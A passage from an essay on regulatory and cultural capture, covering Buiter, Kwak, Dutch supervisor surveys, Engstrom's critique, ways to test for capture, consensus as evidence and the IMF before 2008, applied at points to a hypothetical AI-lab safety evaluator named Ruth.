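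Disclosure is less burdensome, and it helps outsiders detect favouritism. Tabakovic and Wollmann could study the patent office because it publishes its decisions and a register of the people who file applications. Researchers can't study the SEC in the same way unless it discloses the cases it chose not to bring. But naming companies that the SEC had investigated and cleared could damage innocent ones, so it might have to release the information after a delay or without names.

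Coglianese lists other legal safeguards, including limits on private meetings between officials and interest groups, and close court review of an agency's reasons. These safeguards take time and cost money. Stigler cited a study that found natural gas sold between states cost 5% to 6% more than gas sold within a state because of the expense and delay of federal reviews. Large companies can also afford more lawyers than consumer groups can, so a longer procedure may help the industry it is supposed to restrain.

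Carpenter is also unsure who could investigate capture well. Courts can judge whether an agency followed the law but are badly placed to trace an industry's influence. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse proposed giving the job to inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US government departments. They have the power to investigate, but Carpenter worries that they are already too busy. University researchers have the time and the skills, but their institutions increasingly depend on money from companies and government.

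Independent funding would help with that last problem, and with any regulator whose budget the industry can threaten. A regulator that depends on voluntary payments from the companies it inspects has a reason to keep them happy. If the money comes from taxes, or from a levy that companies can't withhold, they lose that direct influence. But in most countries the legislature sets the amount, and Stigler expected an industry's influence to begin there. Companies may still lobby politicians to cut the regulator's budget.

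## What is cultural capture, and can it be told from honest persuasion?

An industry doesn't need to threaten a regulator's budget if the regulator already shares the industry's view of the world. In August 2008, a year into the financial crisis, the economist Willem Buiter told central bankers at their annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) had come to see the world as the financial industry did. His paper, *Central banks and financial crises* (Buiter, 2008), called this "cognitive regulatory capture".

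Varma (2008), in *Buiter on the central banks*, quotes Buiter, who thought officials had ended up "internalising, as if by osmosis" the objectives, interests and outlook of the industry they supervised. He did not think the banks had won control by "buying, blackmailing or bribing" anyone.

Buiter thought the Fed had clearly performed worse than the European Central Bank and the Bank of England, but he blamed capture only in part. Naked Capitalism's *Buiter Provokes Wrath at Jackson Hole* (2008) quotes him as saying that the Fed also feared for its limited independence, and that both problems made it over-react to signs of economic weakness and to the financial sector's worries. But officials who had concluded for themselves that the danger was grave would have behaved the same way. Lehman Brothers collapsed about three weeks after the conference, so the Fed's worries may not have been excessive.

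In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) explained more fully how officials might absorb an industry's outlook and why this is hard to prove.

### Cognitive, social, information and cultural capture

Writers use several terms for industry influence that involves no payment. Buiter's term "cognitive capture" describes a result, that officials think like the industry. "Social capture", which Kwak attributes to Steven Davidoff, refers to one possible cause, the people officials spend time with. "Information capture", a term from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, can happen even if nobody at the agency sympathizes with the industry. American agencies must consider everything that outsiders submit, so an industry can overwhelm an agency with complex material until it gets its way.

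Kwak chose "cultural" because the influence he describes works through unstated shared understandings. He kept "capture" because the industry can end up with the same favourable policies that a bribe would buy. But he accepts that cultural capture doesn't always meet the strict definition of regulatory capture, which requires both intent by the industry and a shift away from the public interest. A bank may deliberately encourage its regulators to identify with it, but they may also do so without anyone planning it, and the bank's position may be a reasonable view of what the public needs.

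Cultural capture still has no settled definition. *Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a review of 39 studies, found seven descriptions of it and ten proposed mechanisms. The review defines it as social and psychological processes that bias regulators' beliefs and behaviour, align them with those of the regulated companies, and push other viewpoints aside. Under that definition, a critic has to show that contact with the industry biased a regulator rather than just informing her.

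### Identity, status and relationships

Kwak proposes three mechanisms of cultural capture and illustrates them with an agency official who meets a lawyer for a Wall Street bank. The official may trust the lawyer because they went to the same law school (identity), look up to her because she earns several times as much (status), or want to stay on good terms with her because their children go to the same school (relationship). Any of these could exist without the others.

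People are more willing to accept a view from someone they regard as one of their own group. Lorenz Goette and colleagues tested whether group membership affects trust among trainee officers in the Swiss army, which had assigned them to platoons at random. The trainees were more trusting and more trustworthy towards members of their own platoon than towards members of other platoons. Homophily can't explain this result, because the trainees had not chosen their platoons.

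Officials who supervise a bank may see it as their own group. In 2010, staff setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the bank's regulator. Regulators usually station a team inside each large bank, so the confusion about who was an outsider is understandable. People also often moved between regulating and lobbying. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists.

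Kwak thinks an official's idea of her own job also matters. An official who sees herself as a guardian of efficient markets will be more receptive to a bank's economic arguments than one who sees herself as defending ordinary people against large companies, even if both want ordinary people to be better off. Until Congress created the consumer bureau in 2010, no federal agency had consumer protection in banking as its main task, so few people became bank regulators to protect consumers. By contrast, people who join the Environmental Protection Agency often do so because they care about the environment.

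Status can influence people who don't identify with the group. Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel gave participants a trivia quiz and announced that some of them were "stars". Participants thought their quiz scores decided who was a star, but the choice was effectively random. They then played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Stars received higher offers than other players.

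Before 2008, banks had several kinds of status. Their staff earned far more than their regulators, and finance attracted 40% of the Princeton students who went straight into work after graduating. Finance also had academic prestige. The old international rules on bank capital treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as a commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. The alternative was to rely on statistical models that some regulators might not understand but that famous economists endorsed. That endorsement was a reason to trust the models, but agreeing with the economists also let a regulator feel sophisticated.

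The third mechanism is the wish to keep the good opinion of people one meets often. In a trust game by Steven Tadelis, players were less likely to cooperate when their partners couldn't see their choices. He kept reshuffling the pairs, so players had little to gain from a good reputation, and they probably just disliked looking bad. Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti similarly found that a supermarket cashier's speed depended on how productive the colleagues behind her were, since they could watch her work, but only if she often shared shifts with them.

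The blogger Steve Randy Waldman noticed the same pull in himself after a meeting with Treasury officials in 2009. He left more sympathetic to them and wrote, "I have been corrupted, a little." Kwak, who went to a similar meeting, notes that the only material benefit was cookies. Banks can afford many more meetings with officials than their critics can. Early in 2011, Gary Gensler, who chaired the agency that regulates derivatives, said that over 90% of its 475 meetings in the previous five months were probably with large institutions or corporations.

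The experiments show that arbitrary groups, meaningless honours and being watched can change how people treat each other. But they mostly measure trust, generosity and effort, not opinions about policy. In the experiment closest to Kwak's claim, Cagri Kumru and Lise Vesterlund found that low-status participants tended to copy a high-status person's charitable gift, while the reverse was less common. Copying a gift is very different from adopting a theory of mortgage risk, so these studies make cultural capture plausible but don't show that it happened to any regulator.

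### US bank regulation before 2008

In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a California resident, sued Citibank, saying the late fees on her credit card broke California law. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that late fees were a form of "interest". This was valuable to Citibank, since federal law lets a national bank follow the interest rules of the state where it is based. Citibank had put its credit-card business in South Dakota because the rules there suited it.

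Twenty-five states and several consumer organisations supported Smiley in the Supreme Court. Fifteen states, the American Bankers Association and the OCC supported Citibank. In 1996 the court ruled for Citibank and deferred to the OCC's reading of the law, although it acknowledged that the OCC seemed to have written the rule because of the litigation.

In 2003 the OCC proposed two further rules that would free national banks from more state laws. Of the more than 2,700 comment letters it received, the vast majority opposed the rules, leaving aside form letters. So did most letters from every category of respondent except miscellaneous writers from the banking industry. The OCC made some changes but kept the central provision. Its officials had heard the case against the rules, so they can't have held their view only because they knew of no other. The number of opposing letters doesn't show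 which side was right, since people who are content seldom write in.

Other agencies also gave the industry much of what it wanted. The Fed let banks expand into the securities business, and the four main banking agencies reduced the capital that banks had to hold against complex mortgage products. The SEC let large investment banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. In return, the SEC gained new powers to oversee these banks but hardly used them.

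Kwak thinks this looks like regulatory capture at first sight, but that it would be difficult to prove under the strict definition. His main reason is that a critic would have to show that the policies were against the public interest as people could have understood it at the time. The crisis doesn't settle that, because a good bet can lose. He compares the regulators to a football team that takes a sensible risk and fails. (He says that he is very sceptical of the idea that the crisis was a freak event, but that it can't be ruled out in principle.)

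There were also respectable arguments for the policies. If a bank can't charge a customer for paying late, it may have to charge everyone more interest, and complying with 50 sets of state rules is expensive. Many economists also believed that free financial markets would direct money to its best uses and make credit cheaper and easier to get. The OCC may even have reached its view on late fees by reading the statute, without any influence from the industry.

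Some decisions are harder to defend. The Fed chose not to check whether mortgage lenders owned by bank holding companies were obeying consumer law, although a 1994 act covered risky mortgages from any lender. The Office of Thrift Supervision let the lender IndyMac backdate an injection of capital to appear sounder than it was. But the Office depended on fees from the firms it regulated and seems to have competed for their business by promising lenient treatment, so its behaviour may be ordinary regulatory capture through money.

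Shared faith in markets is a better candidate for cultural capture. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, a leading finance scholar, argued at the Jackson Hole conference that deregulation was making the world's financial system less stable. The Fed's vice-chair, Donald Kohn, and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers both criticised him strongly, and the Fed did not change course. Robert Shiller had also published research showing that markets are not always efficient and that housing bubbles can happen. Both men worked within economics, and regulators could have learned from either.

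That still doesn't show that identity, status or friendship led them to reject the warnings. Kwak lists other reasons why deregulation prevailed, including academic finance, well-funded conservative think tanks, and presidents since Ronald Reagan who appointed officials who already favoured it. An official who believed in free markets before she met any bankers can't have got that belief from them. Kwak also points out that regulators have always had friends and admired success, so these mechanisms can't explain by themselves why policy changed when it did. He suggests that they grew stronger as finance became more complex, lobbying increased, and bankers' pay pulled further ahead of regulators'. He concludes only that cultural capture probably "lent a helping hand".

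### What the Dutch supervisors said

Most writing about cultural capture relies on cases like these. Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*, tried to measure it. They sent an anonymous questionnaire to everyone who supervised financial firms at the Dutch central bank and the Dutch markets authority, and analysed 254 responses. (The study was a central bank working paper, so one of the two agencies employed the researchers.)

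Supervisors rated their agreement with six statements about the financial sector on a scale from 1 to 7. One statement was that criticism of the sector "feels like a personal insult", and another was that they usually said "we" when talking about it. The average score was 3.22, below the neutral point of 4, so the typical supervisor did not identify strongly with finance. Four similar statements measured how strongly they identified with being supervisors. To measure performance, Veltrop and de Haan asked them how their boss would rate their work, hoping this would discourage boasting. The average was 6.06 out of 7.

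| Relationship | Standardised effect |
|---|---|
| Longer past career in finance → identification with finance | +0.18 |
| Identification with finance → performance | −0.17 |
| The same, for people who identify weakly with being a supervisor | about −0.37 |
| The same, for people who identify strongly with being a supervisor | about −0.03 |

A standardised effect of −0.17 means that when identification with finance is one standard deviation higher, performance is 0.17 standard deviations lower, or about an eighth of a point on the seven-point scale. (The last two rows follow from the study's regression results, with "weakly" and "strongly" meaning one standard deviation below and above the average.) The estimated indirect effect of past employment is far smaller, with about six extra years in finance lowering performance by two or three hundredths of a point through identification.

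The −0.17 also depends on a statistical adjustment. Without it, the correlation between identification with finance and performance was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who identified with finance also tended to identify with being supervisors, and identifying with being a supervisor went with better ratings. The harmful effect appears only when the analysis compares people who identify equally strongly with being supervisors. That may well be the right comparison, but supervisors who felt close to finance did not, as a group, report noticeably worse work.

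A larger problem is that the questionnaire didn't measure leniency. It covered things like whether the supervisor completes assigned duties, which someone could do while being lenient with banks. A lenient supervisor might even get an excellent rating if the boss also sympathised with the banks. The ratings correlated only weakly (0.17) with formal annual evaluations. Because Veltrop and de Haan surveyed everyone only once, they could not tell whether anybody's attachment to finance had changed.

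In a later study, Veltrop and colleagues studied leniency with an experiment and a survey of supervisors at two Dutch agencies. Supervisors who identified with the financial sector were more lenient. Experience in finance again had an indirect effect, which was weaker among people with a strong professional identity. This result is closer to what Kwak's theory predicts than the earlier one, but it still concerns one small country and one industry.

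### Studies of what supervisors do

Other researchers have compared official decisions instead of relying on what supervisors say about themselves. *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* uses an American rule under which federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same bank at fixed intervals. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Differences between banks can't explain the gap, because both examined the same banks and neither chose when. Banks also reported more bad loans under federal supervision, which suggests that state examiners had missed or tolerated some of them.

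*Supranational supervision* examines the transfer of some European banks from national supervisors to a central one. For loans to the same borrower, the central supervisor made banks hold more capital than local supervisors did. It also ended the preferential treatment that local supervisors had given to larger banks.

Both studies show that the choice of supervisor affects how strictly a bank is treated, and both fit the idea that closeness leads to leniency. But local supervisors may also have smaller budgets, have less skill, or want to protect local jobs and lending. Neither study separates these causes from friendship or a shared outlook.

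Evidence about careers has a similar gap. Koetter reports in *Risk in the banking sector* that almost four in ten board members of Europe's national supervisors had worked in the financial industry, and that banks' shares earned unusually high returns when their former employees joined those boards. Investors evidently expected the banks to benefit, but the returns don't show whether they expected favours, more sympathetic supervisors, or rules written by somebody who understood the business.

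### Is it only ideas winning an argument?

In *Corralling Capture*, the legal scholar David Freeman Engstrom doubts that cultural capture is a useful idea. He argues that capture without material reward starts to resemble the marketplace of ideas, in which some ideas win and others lose. Almost any policy can be presented as good for the public. If the banks' case convinced regulators, a critic who calls that capture may only be objecting to the outcome.

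This objection is serious because the critic's evidence is often only that the regulator agrees with the industry and knows people in it. Both would also be true if the industry had persuaded her honestly. A theory that counts every such agreement as capture could never be proved wrong. Engstrom also finds little solid evidence of capture through material reward, so he is not defending the older theory against a newer one.

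Kwak concedes that in most cases it will be impossible to show that cultural capture decided a policy, because people always have several reasons for what they believe. Social pressure also works best when it favours a belief that already has good arguments behind it. A researcher could vary one influence at a time in a laboratory, but Kwak doubts that this is practical in real regulation.

Two years later, in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) repeated that he would "completely concede the identification problem", but offered a case that he thought came close to proof. He pointed to emails from the SEC's investigation of Goldman Sachs over a mortgage investment called ABACUS. James Kidney, a veteran SEC lawyer, wanted to pursue the bank's senior executives. His colleagues disagreed, and Robert Khuzami, the head of enforcement, eventually sided with them. One colleague, Reid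 Muoio, wrote about "good people who have done one bad thing". Kidney had warned the others not to adopt the thinking of the people who sponsored such investments.

Muoio's email is weaker evidence than the "smoking gun" Kwak calls it. It shows sympathy for the kind of people the SEC prosecutes, and Kwak is entitled to find that troubling in a prosecutor. But it doesn't show that the sympathy came from contact with Wall Street, and a lawyer might feel the same about defendants of any kind. Kwak also admits that he can't judge whether the SEC would have won the broader case, and a likely loss would have been a legitimate reason not to bring it.

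Kwak's better reply to Engstrom is that lawmakers who assume only money can corrupt a regulator will guard against bribes but not against other kinds of influence, which industries have an obvious interest in using. He accepts that the present rules might be right, but thinks people should decide that deliberately and not by default. This is a good argument for inexpensive safeguards, but it doesn't show that any particular regulator has been captured.

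### Telling proximity from reasons

Engstrom's objection is much weaker if a researcher can show that an official's belief depends on who presented an argument and not on how good it was. A researcher could give 200 supervisors the same memorandum, telling 100 of them that a banker wrote it and the other 100 that a consumer group did. If 60 of the first group agreed with it but only 40 of the second, the argument couldn't explain the difference, because both groups read the same one.

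Even this wouldn't quite prove bias, since a banker may know more about the subject and so deserve more trust. A better experiment would vary something irrelevant, such as whether the writer went to the reader's university. If that changed readers' conclusions, Kwak's identity mechanism would be at work. Researchers could feasibly run this test on real supervisors, though a result from a questionnaire might not apply to a decision that a bank's future depended on.

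Proximity can also distort a belief when every step in forming it is reasonable. In a dispute where each side has ten good arguments, an official who has lunch with bankers might hear nine of theirs and two from the other side, weigh all eleven fairly, and agree with the banks. Nobody has manipulated her, but she would probably have reached a different conclusion if she had eaten with other people. To detect this, a researcher would have to give her the other side's remaining eight arguments and see whether she changed her mind. Changing the name on a memorandum would not reveal the problem, because she weighs arguments fairly whoever makes them.

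If she had heard too little from one side, hearing its arguments should move her towards it. Kwak expects a person whose belief is tied to her identity or status to be much harder to shift, either by argument or by a better offer from another interest group. But stubbornness doesn't prove capture, because she may have considered the missing arguments years ago and found them weak. Asking her to state the opposing case before she hears it would help distinguish the two. If she can state it accurately and explain what is wrong with it, she probably didn't get her opinion just from the people around her.

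Researchers could also use random assignment to separate the effect of working closely with industry from that of prior beliefs. An agency might randomly choose which supervisors to station inside a bank, and have all of them rate the same anonymous loan files before and after. If those stationed at the bank became more lenient than the others, their earlier opinions couldn't explain it. Comparing the ratings with later defaults would show whether they had lost their judgement or gained expertise. *Regulatory capture's third face of power* (Li, 2023) instead uses ethnography to study how digital trade rules came about. This method can trace how officials come to accept an idea, but it can't show what they would have believed without the industry's influence.

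A regulator's sincerity is very weak evidence that she was honestly persuaded. Kwak draws on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people adjust their beliefs to fit what they do. A regulator who wants to protect ordinary people, but whose career would benefit from siding with banks, will be uncomfortable if she thinks banks harm the public. If she comes to believe that free markets help everyone, the discomfort goes away. So Ruth could sincerely share the laboratory's view of AI risk partly because she hopes to work there.

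None of these tests would show that the belief is false. Ruth may have learned to take a danger seriously from friends at the laboratory, and they may be right about it. Evidence that she would have agreed with them regardless of the facts counts against her judgement.

The 2025 review proposes 33 behavioural indicators of cultural capture, grouped under closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks. A common set of indicators would make agencies easier to compare. But closeness, homogeneity and networks are also normal in a small specialist field, so an agency could score highly on all three even if none of its staff held biased beliefs. Indicators of how officials treat opposing evidence should be more useful.

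### Remedies that don't depend on proof

An agency can recruit people with varied backgrounds, so that fewer of its staff see the industry as their own group. Kwak suggests this as a way to bring in different viewpoints. It would also give officials more colleagues who could tell them when they had heard only one side. But the agency could lose expertise. About half of Dutch financial supervisors came from the industry, and their agencies hired them because new financial products are hard to understand.

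Veltrop and de Haan therefore recommend using training courses and professional associations to strengthen supervisors' attachment to their own profession. Their results suggest that this attachment could offset attachment to finance without requiring anyone to avoid bankers. The idea would cost little and is worth trying, but their survey measured only how attached people were to the profession, not whether courses or associations strengthen that attachment.

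A second approach is to pay someone to argue the other side. An official public advocate could represent consumers whenever an agency makes a rule. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a stronger version, called tripartism, in which a nongovernmental organisation has full access to the regulatory process and can itself take action against violations. Funding matters because volunteers can rarely keep up with an industry. Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition of hundreds of groups, campaigned while Congress debated the new banking laws in 2009 and 2010, but it couldn't match the banks' presence at the agencies when the detailed rules were written.

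The right to take action may matter more than the right to speak. In 2003 the OCC's critics sent it a great many letters and changed little, but an advocate who could challenge the rules in court would have been harder to ignore. Paid advocates also have an advantage over the assigned devil's advocates that Kwak mentions as another option, because an organisation that represents bank customers presumably believes what it says. Such an organisation could itself become too friendly with the agency, and Ayres and Braithwaite hoped that competition between several organisations would limit this risk.

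Rotation means moving supervisors to a different bank every few years, before they become too attached to the people there. Veltrop and de Haan argue against it on the ground that longer-serving supervisors did not identify more with finance. But their own regression results show that longer service went with slightly stronger identification, with a statistically significant standardised effect of 0.14. They also measured attachment to the whole industry, which moving between banks might not change. Rotation is better suited to weakening ties with a particular bank, and they didn't ask about those ties.

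They also doubt that cooling-off periods would help, because supervisors who had left finance still identified with it. That doubt is reasonable for a waiting period before people join a regulator, but Kwak has in mind a longer wait before former officials may lobby their old agency, so that its staff would deal with fewer lobbyists they already know.

Every measure that distances supervisors from companies has a drawback. When Europe's central supervisor took over from national ones, it treated banks more equally, but the banks' risk models became less informative. Kwak notes that relationships also help regulators learn things a company would not tell a stranger. The American system of alternating examiners is one compromise, because state supervisors keep their local knowledge while a less familiar team regularly checks the same bank. An evaluator could copy it by having a second team,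 with no ties to the laboratory, repeat some of Ruth's tests and write its own conclusions before reading hers.

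## Which observations would tell the four apart?

A second team could repeat Ruth's tests and show that her report was wrong, but not why. To find out why, a critic needs observations that would differ depending on which of the four criticisms is right. The table lists five such observations, along with what to expect if none of the criticisms is right and the consensus is well founded. In Ruth's case, "industry" means the AI laboratories.

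| Explanation | Density of ties | Gap between private and public opinion | Lean towards industry | When someone's job or funding changes | Treatment of outside critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homophily | High | Small | None in particular | Views stay much the same | Members seldom meet them |
| Groupthink | High within the deciding group | Large if members hide their doubts, small if they have lost them | None in particular | Doubts come out once a member leaves the group | Members dismiss or caricature them |
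| Regulatory capture | High, especially with industry | Often large | Consistent | Positions follow the incentive | Officials resist critics who want stricter rules and welcome those who want looser ones |
| Cultural capture | High, especially with industry | Small | Consistent | Views last, then fade slowly in new company | Officials are polite to industry's critics but think them naive |
| Well-founded consensus | High in any specialist field | Small | Only where the evidence favours industry | Views stay the same | Members answer new objections and sometimes change their minds |

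Density of ties is nearly useless for telling the four apart, because every explanation predicts dense ties in a small field. Knowing whom the ties are with helps a little, since cultural capture needs regular contact with industry. Regulatory capture can happen without such contact, because a company can threaten a regulator whose staff have never met anyone who works there.

The gap between private and public opinion is small under homophily, because people who chose each other for their shared views have no disagreement to hide, and under cultural capture, because officials believe what they say. The gap is larger under regulatory capture, because at least some officials say what benefits them while doubting it.

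Homophily and groupthink can make a group lean towards or against industry, depending on what its members already believed or what their leader wanted. A team of former campaigners would probably lean against industry. A team of former laboratory staff might lean towards it without any capture, so a lean towards industry does not prove capture. Experts whose consensus is well founded side with industry when it is right, but over many questions they should also side against it.

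A change of job or funding is the closest thing here to an experiment. Suppose Ruth moved to a university post that no laboratory could affect. Her public position should soon change if regulatory capture explained it, but change slowly or not at all if cultural capture did. If groupthink were the explanation, her doubts should emerge even if she moved to the laboratory itself, because she would have left the group that suppressed them. But people choose when to move, and some leave because they have already changed their minds. The evidence would be stronger if a funder closed a whole programme for unrelated reasons and its former staff then began to say something different.

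A sound field may ignore critics whose objections it has already answered, so a refusal to engage is easy to misread. Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, describes the philosopher Alvin Goldman's example of evolutionary biologists who decline to engage with creationists. An observer learns more from how a field treats new objections and whether it is equally patient with critics on both sides.

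### Sincerity and the direction of errors

Two questions do most of the work: do members sincerely believe what they say, and do their errors favour industry?

| | Errors favour industry | Errors have no such lean |
|---|---|---|
| **Members believe what they say** | Cultural capture | Homophily |
| **Members privately doubt it** | Regulatory capture | Groupthink |

Well-founded consensus does not fit in this grid because the people who hold it are sincere and share few errors. The question has to be about errors and not just positions, because an evaluator who agrees with a laboratory may be right.

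Even an impartial evaluator could have a record of mostly lenient errors, because people find lenient errors more easily than harsh ones. A dangerous model may do visible harm once a company releases it, but if the company holds back a safe model, there is no release to show that it was safe. Suppose that 20 of an evaluator's reports turn out to be wrong, and 17 of them were too lenient. If lenient and harsh errors were equally likely and unconnected, the chance of at least 17 lenient ones would be about one in 800. That low probability wouldn't be enough to show that the evaluator was biased, since some harsh errors may never have been found. A fairer test would use models in which researchers had secretly planted or removed a dangerous behaviour, so that they knew the right answers beforehand.

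A researcher can judge sincerity by surveying members anonymously, comparing internal messages with published reports, or interviewing people who have left. None of these methods separates the charges perfectly, because people in groupthink may come to believe what the group says, as Janis expected. Even if nobody on Ruth's team has doubts today, some may have had them in March, so notes from early in the decision would be better evidence than interviews afterwards.

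Capture through money doesn't require anyone to lie either. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, imagines a scientific consensus that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. Several kinds of study support it, and they share no obvious flaw, but tobacco companies turn out to have helped fund them all. The companies may have given leading researchers a reason to produce convenient evidence, which then convinced everyone else. A survey would find no gap between private and public opinion. A funder could get the same result by supporting only researchers who already agreed with it.

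A gap between private doubt and public agreement can also have other causes. In 1956 leading geneticists signed a report for the US National Academy of Sciences on the effects of atomic radiation, and hid major disagreements about what doses were safe. According to the historical work that Miller cites, they feared that physicists would take over the subject if geneticists looked divided, and they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty. No industry had bought their silence, and their reasons were more tactical than a wish to preserve harmony. A critic who finds private doubt should therefore ask what people thought would happen if they voiced it.

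### An example with invented probabilities

Suppose a critic thinks one of the four charges must explain the agreement in Ruth's field and considers them equally likely at the start. The critic then makes three observations and estimates how probable each would be if a given charge were true. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Homophily | Groupthink | Regulatory capture | Cultural capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
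| Starting probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance of finding dense ties | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| *Probability after finding them* | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance of far more doubt in private than in public | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| *Probability after finding it* | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Chance that positions consistently favour industry | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| *Probability after finding that they do* | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.15 |

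At each step she multiplies a charge's current probability by the chance of the observation under that charge, then divides by the total for all four so that the results add up to 1. Dense ties change nothing, because she expected them under every charge. Private doubt puts groupthink ahead. The lean towards industry then moves the lead to regulatory capture, which has a final probability of 0.59. For regulatory capture the products come to 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.08, out of a total of 0.135. (The dense ties cancel out.)

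If she had found no unusual private doubt but the same lean towards industry, cultural capture would be the most likely criticism to fit, at 0.49, followed by regulatory capture at 0.33. One anonymous survey could therefore change which remedy she should recommend.

The calculation leaves out well-founded consensus, which a real critic should include. Suppose she adds it as a fifth explanation, as likely as the others at the start, and gives it a 0.1 chance of producing private doubt and a 0.3 chance of producing a lean towards industry. The final probability is then 0.56 for regulatory capture and 0.05 for well-founded consensus. Without the private doubt, well-founded consensus would have a probability of 0.16, which is too high to ignore.

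The calculation also assumes that the observations are independent given each charge, which may be wrong. If a laboratory's threats cause both the silence and the lenient reports, the two should appear together more often than 0.4 × 0.8 implies. If the lenient reports always accompanied the private doubt, the final probability of regulatory capture would be about 0.65. A bigger weakness is that the critic chose the probabilities herself. Someone who thought private doubt was as likely under cultural capture as under regulatory capture would find the two charges equally probable.

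### When is agreement evidence of truth?

An outsider who can't check the experts' work may want to rely on their agreement. As Goldman explained, a second expert's agreement supports a claim only if she is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

Suppose a listener has heard one expert make a claim and thinks it 50% likely to be true. A second expert then agrees. If that expert would agree 90% of the time when the claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false, the listener should now think it 75% likely. If the listener instead hears ten disciples of the first expert, who would repeat the claim whether or not it was true, the probability stays at 50%.

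Goldman inferred that experts' views must be at least partly independent of one another. Miller thinks this is the wrong requirement for individuals, because a large research group whose members divide the work and rely on each other's results can do better than isolated people. He argues instead that agreement is evidence of truth when shared knowledge explains it better than luck, bias or a tactical decision to agree. He gives three conditions, each of which a field can meet to varying degrees.

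Agreement among a field's members is strong evidence about the facts only if they mean the same thing by what they agree on and accept the same standards of evidence. In 1994 a United Nations conference in Cairo produced a consensus document on population. On one account, the document succeeded partly because countries could interpret terms such as "family planning" in their own ways. Two evaluators who both call a model "safe" may likewise have different dangers in mind.

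Evidence from varied methods must also appear to support the same conclusion, and members must not ignore results that seem to contradict it. If ten teams run the same test and it has a hidden flaw, all ten will be wrong. Miller asks only for apparent agreement in the evidence because experts can reasonably differ over how to weigh different kinds of study.

Miller's last condition is that the people who agree should be socially diverse in ways relevant to the question. For passive smoking, they should include researchers without tobacco-company funding, and both smokers and non-smokers. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga doesn't think this is strictly necessary, because he thinks a rigorous procedure that takes in all the available evidence is enough. He adds that too much diversity can make it harder to assess the evidence consistently. The tobacco case is a good reply when outsiders can't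 see how a funder has shaped the evidence, but Stegenga's position is stronger when they can repeat the experiments themselves.

Miller does not require unanimity. If 100 experts each independently have a 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all of them accept it is only 0.6%, though at least 90 will accept it almost 99% of the time. A few dissenters are therefore normal in a sound field.

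When these conditions aren't met, the number of people who believe a claim gives outsiders no extra reason to believe it. The claim may still be true, and the members' own reasons for it may be good, but somebody would have to examine those reasons directly.

### The IMF before 2008

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors its member countries' economies and is supposed to warn them of danger. From 2004 until the financial crisis began in mid-2007, it gave few clear warnings. In a January 2011 report, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office blamed both groupthink and "intellectual capture", along with incomplete economic models, departments that did not share information, and weak management.

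For *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*, Lamdany, Wagner and colleagues (2011) read internal and published documents and gathered evidence from interviews, focus groups and workshops with current and former staff, members of the IMF's Executive Board, national officials and private financial organisations. They treated agreement among several sources as confirmation and discarded outlying views unless they found other support for them. This common way of handling interviews doesn't suit the subject well, because a lone dissenter may be the best witness to groupthink. They also knew the outcome when they investigated, as Janis did when he studied policy fiascos.

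| Observation | What the evaluators found | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | Staff were a cohesive group of macroeconomists | Homophily, but weakly |
| Private and public opinion | Many staff feared the consequences of dissent, but confidential Board discussions largely matched the public message | Some self-censorship alongside sincere optimism |
| Lean | The IMF praised light regulation in the United States and recommended the American and British approaches to others | Either form of capture, or a shared faith in markets |
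| Change of job or funding | Former staff gave evidence, but the explanation of the failure does not separate their answers | Nothing either way |
| Outside critics | IMF reports rarely mentioned outside analysts who saw the risks growing | Homophily or groupthink |

The evaluators defined groupthink as the tendency of homogeneous, cohesive groups to stay within one way of thinking and not challenge its premises. This definition leaves out the drive for agreement that Janis put at the centre of his theory, which makes it close to value homophily. The evaluators had good evidence of groupthink in their sense, since staff widely believed that market discipline would keep banks out of serious trouble and that crises were unlikely in rich countries.

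The evidence for groupthink in Janis's sense is much weaker, because people at the IMF objected openly. The IMF's failure was not acting on their dissent, rather than an illusion of unanimity. In spring 2005 one Board member said the favourable assessment described only "the calm before the storm". Most of the staff who reviewed a 2006 report were unconvinced by its claim that financial innovation had made banks more resilient. Raghuram Rajan, whose warning at Jackson Hole the Fed did not act on, was the IMF's chief economist. The IMF put his speech on its website, but his concerns didn't influence its programme of work. The usual explanation was that colleagues thought the danger improbable, and some said that others objected to his taking the lead on their subject.

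Other staff kept quiet, mostly because they feared someone more powerful. Several senior people thought strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career". Some felt they could not speak frankly to the largest member governments because those governments owned the IMF. In some large rich countries, officials pressed staff to tone down criticism, and governments occasionally asked the IMF to replace members of the team that assessed them. This resembles regulatory capture by threat, except that the captors would be governments, which the IMF oversees, rather than banks. But staff and managers reported no overt pressure over the United States, where the failure mattered most. The evaluators concluded that political constraints had not been a major factor, except possibly through self-censorship.

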